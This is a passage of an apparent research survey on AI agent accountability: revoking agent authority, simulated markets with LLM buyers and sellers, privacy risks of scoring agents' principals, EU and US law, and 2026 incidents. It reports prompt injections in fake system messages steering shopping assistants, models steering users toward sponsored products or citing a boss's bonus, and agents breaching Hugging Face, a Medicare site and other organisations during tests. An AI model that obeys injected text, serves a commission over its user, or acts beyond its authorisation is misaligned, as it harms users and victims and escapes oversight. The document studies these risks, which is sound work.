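Shutting down the worker would be the wrong response if a colleague was using it too. Zhu and Wang instead try to establish "root-scoped quiescence", which means that one principal's withdrawn grant can no longer cause any new action, while work under other grants continues. The procedure has four parts:

1. **The cut.** A ledger permanently retires the traveller's grant, after which nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The ledger also fixes a list of the providers involved and of all messages already sent under the grant.
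2. **The barriers.** Each provider installs a barrier at the point where it commits to an action, such as confirming a room. From then on it refuses anything that relies on the old grant. It issues a receipt for each outstanding action that it accepted before the barrier, including any that arrived after the cut.
3. **The messages in transit.** Every message has a unique identifier and must end in exactly one way: a listed provider accepts it, a barrier stops it, or it expires. Without this accounting, two providers could both truthfully report that they had no work left while a booking was on its way from one to the other.
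4. **The shared work.** The worker can continue a task only by switching it explicitly to a grant that is still valid and sufficient by itself, such as the colleague's. Otherwise the worker could keep using the traveller's authority simply because it was still authorised for someone else.

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and the old grant can have no further effects. "Not quiescent" means there is a known problem, such as an open job or a message unaccounted for. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and it does not become a success however long one waits. A quiescent verdict does not undo anything that has already happened. If the hotel confirmed the room two seconds after the cut but before its barrier was in place, the booking stands, and a receipt shows when it happened.

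Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases and got the expected outcome in all of them. The most useful cases compared ways of stopping the same scheduled action. The action went through both times when the user only cancelled the task, and it also went through when the ledger made the cut but the provider had no barrier. When the provider also had a barrier, it refused the action both times. A service that offers only a "cancel" button or a way to revoke tokens may therefore leave the main problem unsolved, because scheduled actions could still go through.

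A separate program checked the records of all 17 cases and agreed with the results. It also rejected all 44 altered versions. Zhu and Wang had recalculated the digital fingerprints in these versions, so the checker could detect the changes only because the events no longer made sense. However, they wrote the cases, the prototype and the checker themselves, and no live provider took part. The "purchases" were entries in a local ledger. The perfect score shows that the prototype follows its specification in these 17 cases, but it doesn't give a failure rate for real queues and booking systems.

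### Providers that cannot be shown to have stopped

Suppose the Lisbon hotel's website offers no way to look up a pending job, no barrier, no expiry date and no receipt. The hotel may have dropped the queued booking, or it may confirm it tomorrow. The two cases look the same from outside, so no protocol can tell them apart. Zhu and Wang's procedure returns "indeterminate" in this case. Liu and colleagues give a similar proof for gateways. A receiver's records can be identical whether or not the gateways behind it enforced the revocation.

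The other prototypes have the same limit. VERA can work out that an agent should have lost its authority but can't show that a silent provider has stopped serving it. A heartbeat puts a time limit on new requests but not on a job the provider has already accepted. The traveller could ask their bank to refuse the charge, but the hotel might still hold the room and claim payment for it.

None of these papers reports a test across independent organisations. VERA's main test had 20 company domains, but they were labels in an experiment that one team ran. The gateway study used several programs written by other people, but Liu and colleagues operated all the servers. Every design needs some cooperation, whether it is a signed list of agents, a public key stored in advance or a barrier at the point of sale. These tests could not show whether a business such as a hotel would agree to install that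 barrier.

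## Experiments with AI agents as buyers and sellers

Reputation can give sellers a reason to behave well only if buyers' agents notice it and use it for the buyer's benefit. Since 2025, researchers have tested both conditions by putting language models into simulated shops and markets. Many published results come from models that companies have since replaced, so it matters which model produced each result.

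### How far ratings move a choice

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that shows eight products on one page, and asked three AI models from 2025 to choose one that would suit a typical person. They ran about 500 trials for each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each trial, they shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

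They then fitted a standard model of choice. If a change adds $b$ to a product's appeal, its chance of being chosen rises from $p$ to

$$\frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 stars gives $b = 0.49$. The table shows the effect on a product that each model would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The figures for doubling the reviews follow from the published coefficients.

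| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

When GPT-4.1 was the buyer, a seller whose rating rose by 0.1 stars could charge 67 percent more and still be chosen as often. The seller could charge about a third more with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a quarter more with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fake ratings would therefore pay well, because each costs a few cents or less on the ERC-8004 registries. The agents had no way to tell a bought rating from an earned one, so the experiment measures how much they relied on ratings but not how well they could spot fake ones.

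The agents also used ratings unreliably. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15 percent of the time.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) compares how ratings and brand names affect the way models rank products. Across 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 percent of the variation in the rankings, and brand explained 1.2 percent. Invented brands with good figures came first just as real ones did, and a familiar name helped mainly when the figures were middling. A whitewasher therefore loses little by changing names if it can quickly buy good ratings for the new one.

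An offer's source may still influence newer models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) classes 44 of the 106 shopping sources it rated for GPT-5.6 Luna as positive or negative rather than neutral, but only 12 of 209 accommodation sources. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the counts were 15 of 77 shopping sources and 8 of 213 accommodation sources. If these labels reflect the models' preferences, the source of an accommodation offer would usually have little influence on their choices.

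### Claims that nobody has checked

A dishonest seller can also invent a credential. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Microsoft released as open-source software. Assistant agents look for a restaurant or building contractor for customers, and other agents represent the businesses. The agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses.

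The team gave some businesses false descriptions. One restaurant claimed a Michelin listing and an award nomination, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at competitors. Some descriptions contained prompt injections, which were fake system messages telling the assistant to choose that restaurant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the most aggressive injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses with false credentials or invented popularity, and injections often diverted all their payments. These results are from 2025, when the better models were already much more resistant than GPT-4o.

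An assistant that resists a false claim to a Michelin star may still be unable to recognise a true one. The market's protocol has no action for checking a certificate with its issuer, so an assistant could only believe the claim or ignore it. An assistant that ignored all such claims would do well in this test, but honest businesses would then gain nothing from earning credentials.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase a claim about a product could offset, assuming the claim was true. They showed a model two equivalent products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the increase that each sentence offset for headphones.

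| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

Claude Sonnet usually preferred the expert-recommended headphones at equal prices, but its figures are low because it switched as soon as they cost slightly more. The expert's field also mattered. With GPT-4o, a recommendation from audio experts offset only 1.9 percent of the price of a coffee machine, compared with 21.6 percent for one from a suitable expert. These are mostly older models, and the percentages shifted by several points when Buecheler and colleagues reworded the request. Still, a seller has an obvious reason to inflate its customer count tenfold if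 nobody checks it.

Even accurate reputations don't help an agent that doesn't compare sellers. In Bansal and colleagues' market, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

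### One fraudster behind several sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tests newer models against a Sybil attack. Twelve buyers and twelve sellers trade used cars over 50 rounds. One fraudster runs three, six or nine of the sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones, varying the writing style so that the listings look unrelated. A poor car is worth $5,000, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000.

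Each buyer sees up to five listings, each with a reputation score based on the seller's last ten votes. When one of the fraudster's identities falls below 0.3, the fraudster drops it and returns under a new one with a score of 0.8. This is whitewashing without any penalty for newcomers, since the new identity starts with a good score.

GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash avoided most of the fraud. With three fake sellers, the fraudster took less than 5 percent of the market's revenue. With nine fake sellers, three quarters of the total, it took 10 to 17 percent, and Gemini's buyers lost less than the others. But the buyers' suspicion also hurt honest trade, because they made only about six bids a round instead of ten.

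The scores contained useful information that the buyers didn't fully use. Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while the fraudster's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The buyers could also compare the price with the description and remember their own bad purchases. Karten and colleagues also ran markets with the scores hidden but report results only for visible scores, so it isn't clear how much the scores helped.

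Buyers did substantially better with a prompt that included normal prices for each quality of car, a warning that some sellers lie, and instructions to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six fake sellers, this prompt reduced the fraudster's share of revenue from Gemini buyers by about 30 percent and moved the buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

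Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for detecting fake sellers, buying well and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose only from 88 to 92 percent, but the task gradually got harder during training. They tested the prompt and the training on different models and with different measures, so the results don't show which works better.

### Advice that pays the adviser

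A careful shopping agent can still serve its buyer badly if its provider earns a commission on a hotel that doesn't suit the buyer. In the mock shop, all three models penalised products labelled "Sponsored", but nobody had told them to favour sponsors, so the result doesn't show how they would behave if a provider did.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a less visible method, in which a shopping assistant influences the user's choice through the questions it asks. For example, a travel assistant could ask whether the traveller would like a rooftop pool when only the hotel that pays commission has one. The experiment used 40 invented shopping cases, and the sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. After neutral questions, a language model chose the sponsored product in only those 16 cases. After questions designed to favour the sponsor, it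 also chose the sponsored product in 12 of the other 24 cases, or half of those where another product was better. A softer version that mentioned the platform's incentive without targeting the questions changed no choices.

Users can sometimes protect themselves by adding a short request to their prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and found that a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the sponsor's advantage on every model. This remedy doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products. Users also have to know to make the request, and it can't help them find a cheaper hotel if the assistant never retrieves it.

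Agents can also fail to follow simple instructions without any conflict of interest. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how GPT-4.1 Nano chose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. The model tended to favour high ratings, and picked the cheapest seller 48.4 percent of the time. Instructing it to prioritise price raised this to only 70 percent.

Disclosure looks like a weak safeguard here, as Genasci Smith and colleagues argued. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave models a business decision that affected their boss's bonus. In one trial, the model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and push profits just past the target for a $250,000 bonus. Models in these tests could openly mention the bonus but still cite it as a business reason for their recommendation, when they should have set it aside. Similarly, a travel assistant might disclose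 its commission and still recommend the expensive hotel.

All these conflicts were written into prompts or test cases. A real provider can also shape an assistant through training and product design, and outsiders rarely see the results. *TourMart* (2026), a proposed method for auditing commissions in AI travel agents, points out that companies usually test whether a change leads to more bookings. Such a test counts a booking at a worse hotel with a higher commission as a success.

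### Ratings with and without a bond

There is much less evidence on whether sanctions change agents' conduct. The most direct test is *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o for every buyer and seller. Sellers choose whether to make good or poor products and how to describe them. An honest seller earns $4 on a good product and $1 on a poor one, but a seller who passes off a poor product as good earns $6 and costs the buyer $4.

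In half of the markets, buyers had only ratings. In the others, sellers who advertised a product as good could also deposit $8 as a warrant, a form of bond. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the description, and a seller who had lied forfeited the deposit. If buyers challenge a fraction $c$ of false descriptions, lying under a warrant earns $6 - 8c$ dollars on average. Lying is therefore less profitable than selling a good product when $c$ exceeds a quarter.

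Over five runs of each market, warrants reduced the average number of misdescribed sales from 45.8 to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to about 462. The share of sales that were misdescribed fell from about 13 percent to 3 percent. Sellers earned about a third more, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers found a similar pattern.

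In the markets with only ratings, every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game when questioned, and 63 percent showed an intention to return under a new identity. These answers are weaker evidence than the sellers' actual sales, because asking about a loophole may suggest it to them.

In a further experiment, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and planted news of higher fees, debts or a price war, expecting the pressure to encourage cheating. In markets with only ratings, misdescribed sales instead fell below 10 on average, a bigger drop than warrants had produced in the main experiment. Adding warrants nearly eliminated cheating in the fee and debt scenarios but made little difference in the price war (8.0 misdescribed sales with warrants, 9.8 without). Lei and colleagues think the price war weakened warrants by squeezing profits. But the platform fixed all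 prices, so the price war seems to have existed only in the messages, and GPT-4o may have been responding to their wording as much as to the financial incentives.

Other comparisons provide even weaker evidence. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compared several ways of governing a market of DeepSeek-V3 agents but ran each only once, so chance could explain the ranking. There seem to be no tests that isolate the effect of fines or of exclusion from a market, and none on the newest models.

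### Who is being deterred

The warrants changed the rules and the record of earlier rounds that GPT-4o read, but not the model itself. Karten and colleagues used training to make buyers better at spotting fraud and, in another simulated market, to teach a firm not to sell below cost, but they did not train sellers to be honest. Training sellers on their profits after fines might make them more honest, or it might teach them which lies buyers rarely challenge.

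Neither approach tests how the operator would respond, though the operator matters most in the theory of incentives. No operator lost money when a simulated seller forfeited its $8, and sellers' budgets were reset every round. A real firm that lost deposits might improve its products, but it could also switch to a less scrupulous model or leave the bond out of the agent's instructions. A firm set on fraud could tell its agent to lie whatever the penalty.

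Simulated markets also leave out most of the history that makes reputation valuable. Bansal and colleagues' agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, and the used-car market lasted only 50 rounds. The Lisbon hotel might deal with the same booking firm for years, with no known end date. That uncertainty could keep the firm honest for longer than a simulated seller, but a long relationship could also let it build up enough business to make one large theft worthwhile.

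## Risks of scoring agents for the people behind them

A score can discipline the party behind an agent only if that party can't get rid of the score. For this reason, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends limiting the influence of each principal instead of each address, and Gatta and colleagues worry about identities with no verified, lasting principal behind them. But the traveller on the Lisbon trip is also a principal. If hotels, airlines and restaurants rate whoever is behind the agent, they will gradually compile a file on the traveller, and much of it will be about the software's behaviour.

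### How a lasting score can harm people

A score that works at every site needs an identifier that every site recognises, and sites can use that identifier to combine what they know about a person. Suppose ten million people have one. One in 1,000 has stayed at the Lisbon hotel, one in 2,000 uses a certain dental clinic, and one in 500 gives to a certain charity. If these habits are independent, on average only 0.01 people would match all three by chance. Someone who knows these three facts about the traveller could pick out the right record without seeing a name.

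Chan and colleagues warn that leaked logs of agents' activity could show attackers which users are worth targeting. The logs could also show which websites an agent often visits, where an attacker could plant a prompt injection.

A principal's score, including any errors in it, follows the person from one agent to the next. Switching to a better agent would not clear the hotel's complaint about the fourteen nights. People who can afford only a cheap, unreliable agent would also get worse ratings than richer people who gave the same instructions.

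Raters can also retaliate. A hotel could give a bad rating to a traveller who disputes a charge, so some travellers would pay for rooms they never ordered. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, because fear of retaliation had kept buyers from rating sellers honestly. The operator of an open registry could not impose such a rule on everyone who reads it.

The mere existence of a record may harm a whistleblower. Suppose a nurse's agent sends documents to a regulator under the same identifier it uses for shopping. If the hospital obtains the log, it can look for that identifier elsewhere to try to identify the nurse. The nurse could use an agent with no record, but only if the regulator accepts one, and such agents will look suspicious once most agents have records.

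Finally, whoever keeps the records decides which complaints count, how long they stay on file and who sees them. If major hotels and airlines relied on the record keeper, most people would have little choice but to deal with it.

### Evidence from credit reporting

US credit bureaus have kept files like this for decades. Lenders tell the bureaus how people repay their debts, and the bureaus sell reports to other lenders. For a 2013 study, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check nearly 3,000 of their reports. About 26 percent of participants disputed something that might affect their credit score, and 21 percent got at least one report changed. The corrections moved about 5 percent into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

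These figures only roughly measure accuracy, because people can't dispute an error they don't notice, and a bureau may delete a correct entry because the lender failed to confirm it. Still, a 5 percent error rate would be serious for a register of agents' principals. If the register covered ten million people, half a million would have a materially worse score than they deserved.

About four in five of the people who filed disputes got some change. In 2015 the FTC reported that, of 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, 84 still thought some of the information was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that credit bureaus did little of the checking themselves and passed about 85 percent of disputes to the company that had supplied the information. A register of agents that worked this way would send a dispute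 about the Lisbon hotel's complaint back to the hotel to check.

US law gives people the right to see their file and dispute what is in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything wrong or unverifiable. Most negative entries expire after seven years. A business that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so and name the bureau, which is often how people discover an error.

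The comparison between credit scores and agents' scores fails in several ways. A missed loan payment is a fairly definite fact reported by a known lender, while an agent's rating may be an opinion from an unknown address. Credit bureaus sometimes mix up people with similar names. Cryptographic keys should largely prevent this, but they can't show whether the traveller or the software caused the fourteen nights. Lenders can check whether credit scores predict missed payments, but nobody has comparable evidence for agents' scores. A 30-day investigation would also be very slow for software, since an agent making two calls a second could present a wrong score 5.2 million times in that period.

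### What the law covers

The EU AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025, by private companies as well as public authorities. Article 5(1)(c) applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places on the market, puts into service or uses an AI system to evaluate or classify natural persons or groups of persons over a certain period of time.
2. The evaluation is based on their social behaviour, or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
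3. The social score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of certain persons or groups. This treatment must either occur in social contexts unrelated to those in which the data was originally generated or collected, or be unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity. Either is enough.

A hotel probably acts legally if it asks a traveller for a deposit because their score reflects several unpaid hotel bills. A landlord who refuses the traveller a flat because of cancelled hotel bookings may be breaking the law, since the contexts look unrelated. If every hotel refused the traveller over one late cancellation, that could be disproportionate. These are arguments about how the law applies, and no court seems to have decided a case about agents' scores. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines allow an online shop to reward customers who buy often and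 return little.

The ban protects people, so it would usually not cover a score for a booking company. It also applies only to AI systems, and a plain average of ratings, calculated by a rule that a human wrote, may not count as one.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

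In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a score can count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A bureau therefore can't escape the GDPR's limits on such decisions just because a bank makes the final choice. In February 2025, the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the automated system used their data. That case began when a company refused someone a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, so the right can apply even when little money is at stake.

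SCHUFA seems easy to extend to a register whose scores decide which travellers hotels accept, although refusing one room may not affect anyone significantly, and a court would also have to decide who controls an open registry. People have a right to have wrong personal data corrected and sometimes erased, which is hard to reconcile with ERC-8004, where nobody can delete a rating. The court that decided SCHUFA held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Travellers might therefore have fewer rights against a hotel that knows them only by a strong pseudonym.

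Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a "consumer report" can concern a person's character or general reputation, if someone uses it or expects to use it to decide eligibility for personal credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes, including some transactions that the consumer starts. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the FTC's claim that it had acted as a consumer reporting agency by marketing online profiles to recruiters. The settlement shows how the FTC read the law, but no court decided in that case whether its reading was correct.

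The Act might well cover a company that sold travellers' scores to hotels. It generally exempts a hotel's report of its own dealings with a guest, as well as reports on companies themselves. If a program on a blockchain runs the registry, it isn't clear who would have to answer a dispute within 30 days.

### Pseudonyms and an escrowed register

Many designs reveal more about an agent's principal. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, a protocol called x401 lets any online service request proof of who authorised an agent's actions. Other designs hide the principal's identity from the businesses that deal with the agent but let somebody recover it later.

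Hadfield and colleagues described a registry that came out of a workshop Hadfield held with the Center for AI Safety in August 2026. Its pseudonymous identifiers would be "pairwise", which normally means that each business sees a different one, so an airline and a hotel can't match their records. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, but a plate shows everyone the same number.

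The registry can also hold a profile of the agent that lists its model, its permissions and the identity of its principal. The agent can let a business query parts of this profile. A neutral third party could hold sensitive data in escrow and disclose it only through due process of law, and only if the agent's actions had caused harm.

The conditions for ordinary tracing are much vaguer. Businesses and other third parties could ask the registry to trace an agent to a legal person "as necessary", but Hadfield and colleagues do not say who decides what is necessary. Chan and colleagues also do not say who should be able to ask an intermediary for an identity. If a hotel could get the traveller's name just by alleging an unpaid bill, the pseudonym would protect the traveller only until someone made a complaint.

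A registry that holds the links between pseudonyms and principals could unmask any of those principals at any time, even if its rules forbid it. If a government, criminals or a dishonest manager gained control of the registry, they could connect a person's separate pseudonyms and perhaps refuse to register that person's agents. Competing registries would limit this power, but a principal with a bad record at one could start afresh at another unless the registries compared names.

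### China's split records

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system in which two agencies each hold part of the link between a person and their agents. The Ministry of Public Security checks the person's identity, including their face, and gives the State Information Center a reference number instead of a name. The State Information Center links that number to the person's agents and issues each agent a credential to prove that a verified person is behind it. Companies go through the same process, except that a business registration service verifies them.

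| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and legal identity | The person's agents |
| State Information Center | Reference number and the person's agents | The legal identity |
| Hotel or other business | The agent's address and proof of a verified principal | The reference number and legal identity |

To identify the traveller, a legal authority must first compel the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then compel the ministry to match it to a name. Neither agency can make the match alone, and a thief who broke into one would get only half of the link. The hotel can't identify anyone itself and must persuade the authorities to start a trace, which seems unlikely for an unpaid bill.

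The law requires a valid legal instrument for each step, but no technical control blocks an improper request. He et al. acknowledge that the Chinese state can lawfully compel both agencies, so a captured authority could unmask people in bulk if the legal framework allowed it. The system does not notify the person being traced. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to reconstruct a trace.

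The State Information Center can also see when several agents share one reference number, which gives it a profile of everything registered to the person behind them. It can cut off all of those agents at once without knowing the person's name. In principle it does so only when an authorised government agency formally asks, but He and colleagues say nobody has settled which agencies qualify or how a person could appeal.

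A trace can also lead to the wrong person. Someone who passes the identity check once can register any number of agents, so a fraudster could pay a poor person to register hundreds. If sub-agents share their parent's key, the trace can't show which of them acted.

He and colleagues wrote before the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements. They work for the institutions and companies behind the system, and He has a financial interest in it. Registration was voluntary at the time, although businesses could require it.

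China's agent-interconnection standards are a separate project. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes them as guiding technical documents. Lin and Zhang report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026) that organisers issued more than 2,000 traceable identity codes at a Beijing conference. Lin and Zhang don't say who can trace the codes, so the codes are not evidence that the split-record system works.

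### Sharing a reputation without sharing a name

Pairwise pseudonyms protect a traveller by making one hotel's complaint useless to other hotels. If one hotel knows the traveller as A17 and another as K42, the second hotel can't connect a warning about A17 to its own guest. A registry could combine the ratings and send each hotel a total, but it would then hold the combined record that the pseudonyms were supposed to prevent.

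The Chinese system instead gives each agent the same public address everywhere, so businesses can share its record and link its activities. But the principal can abandon that agent and register another without businesses seeing the connection. He et al. concede that platforms can't ban a principal or see repeat offences.

Selective disclosure could recover some of what is lost. The traveller's device would hold the full record and prove one statement about it, for example that it contains fewer than two complaints, without revealing the rest. The difficulty is getting people to include complaints against themselves. Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, tackle this with an anonymous account that others can penalise later:

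1. When a user acts, their software proves that the account is in good standing and gives the service a one-time ticket.
2. If the service later finds misconduct, it posts a penalty against that ticket on a public board.
3. The user's software has to check the board and apply any penalties. Before the user can act again, it must prove that it has done so recently, say within 24 hours.
4. Each new version of the account cancels the one before it, so the user can't return to a clean copy.

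The service never learns whose account it has penalised. Shih and colleagues report that the server checks a proof in under 4 milliseconds and that the user's device needs less than a second. In their example of anonymous editing on Wikipedia, an established user could make about ten edits a day and a user with a low score only one. Without this limit, someone banned just after checking the board could act freely for a day. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) similarly lets platforms block a person across sites without linking that person's accounts.

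These methods don't need a registry that can unmask people. *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* argues that letting a third party remove someone's privacy at any time is too harsh a punishment for misbehaviour. But as with Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms, the hotel could turn the traveller away but couldn't sue over an unpaid bill.

The methods also work only if people can't easily get another account. The EU's digital identity wallets could eventually help, since each country must issue one unique set of identity data per person. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that a phone can prove possession of a valid credential in under a second without revealing who holds it. However, the published specifications for these proofs leave out pseudonyms. The current wallet design also lets users hold several pseudonyms at one site and delete them, which would make it easy to drop a bad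 reputation and start again. Pseudonyms limited to one per person are a written requirement that has not yet been implemented.

Even if wallets supplied that limit, a proof could show only that the traveller had counted every complaint, not that the complaints were fair. If many businesses shared a record, someone would also have to decide who may add penalties and how much each one counts. The flow-based scores described earlier would be even harder to keep private, because they depend on who has dealt with whom. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed framework for scoring agents, lists the trade-off between privacy and verification among its unsolved problems.

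The practical evidence is thin too. The software accompanying the research, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), carries a warning that it is full of security vulnerabilities and meant only for performance tests. Shih and colleagues assume that users hide their internet addresses, which many shopping agents won't do. The Lisbon hotel will usually need the guest's name and a payment card anyway, so even a perfect proof could at best stop the hotel from linking this stay to the traveller's other dealings. To contest the complaint about the fourteen nights, the traveller would have to show which booking was theirs.

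## Incidents, platform disputes and public consultations

The exposure window starts when someone decides to revoke an agent's authority. In the best-known incidents of 2026, most of the delay came before that decision, while nobody knew whose agents were responsible or, in one case, that anything had happened.

### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation, and took steps to contain them. This account comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, both published in August.

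The other intrusion took longer to discover. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, found out in September after OpenAI notified it, according to McMullen's *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. The agent had reached nonpublic files, but a government review later found no sensitive personal data in them, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports.

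| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics site |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | June |
| Victim knew about it | By 16 July | September |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | August |
| Delay before OpenAI knew | 7 to 9 days | 1 to 3 months |
| Delay before the victim knew | At most 5 days | 2 to 4 months |

Faster revocation would hardly have changed either outcome, because even a system that withdrew authority within a second would have had to wait for OpenAI to recognise the agents as its own. A credential wouldn't have helped much either, because intruders don't ask a website to accept them, and a scheme such as Web Bot Auth works only for agents that identify themselves voluntarily.

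Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI had traced it, but the Australian agency depended on OpenAI to tell it that there had been an intrusion and who was responsible. McMullen argues that governments investigating such incidents need records they hold themselves. McMullen's company, AmanTrue, sells control systems for agents, but the argument seems right whoever supplies the records. An ordinary server log might have revealed the access in June if someone had been checking it.

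Naming the company was also much quicker than working out what each agent instance had done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, appeared more than five weeks after OpenAI identified the agents.

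Responsibility was easy to assign in both cases because the agents were still in testing, so OpenAI was their developer, operator and principal, with no customer or other firm to share the blame. OpenAI also examined its own records and came forward. Neither case shows what happens when nobody can find the developer, or when the developer finds the evidence and keeps quiet.

Such cases would rarely appear on a list of agent incidents, because a break-in that nobody connects with an AI agent looks like any other unsolved break-in. The delays in the table therefore can't be treated as typical, and they may well be shorter than usual.

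Another large developer was also slow to disclose incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The public announcement came at least three months after the earliest of these tests, although Anthropic may have told the organisations sooner.

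### Eighteen days without two models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for 18 days because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, according to Biometric Update.

This revoked people's access to a model, not an agent's access to a hotel, and it was comparatively simple technically because one company controlled both models and could switch them off without waiting for thousands of relying parties to download a list. But the company didn't know which users the order covered, so it shut out everyone.

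Ordinary identity binding might not have prevented this, because a name and a payment card don't establish nationality. A company account may serve employees from a dozen countries, and it isn't obvious whose nationality counts when an agent works overnight for all of them. Anthropic would have needed to know who was behind each request and to have checked that person's nationality beforehand.

Collecting passports from every user would create the privacy risks discussed earlier. A digital wallet could in principle prove someone's citizenship without revealing their name, but users would have to enrol before an order arrived. Some companies already require advance checks for their more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing verify and monitor users, and can withdraw their access. But each company sets its own criteria, so a user one company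 excludes may still qualify with another.

Better binding would have narrowed the shutdown but would not have settled whether it was justified. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could get the order reviewed. A foreign researcher who lost access by mistake would have the same difficulty getting a review as a traveller whose agent was wrongly revoked by an issuer.

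### Amazon and the unmarked shopping assistant

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about whether an agent has to identify itself to a website. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating it.

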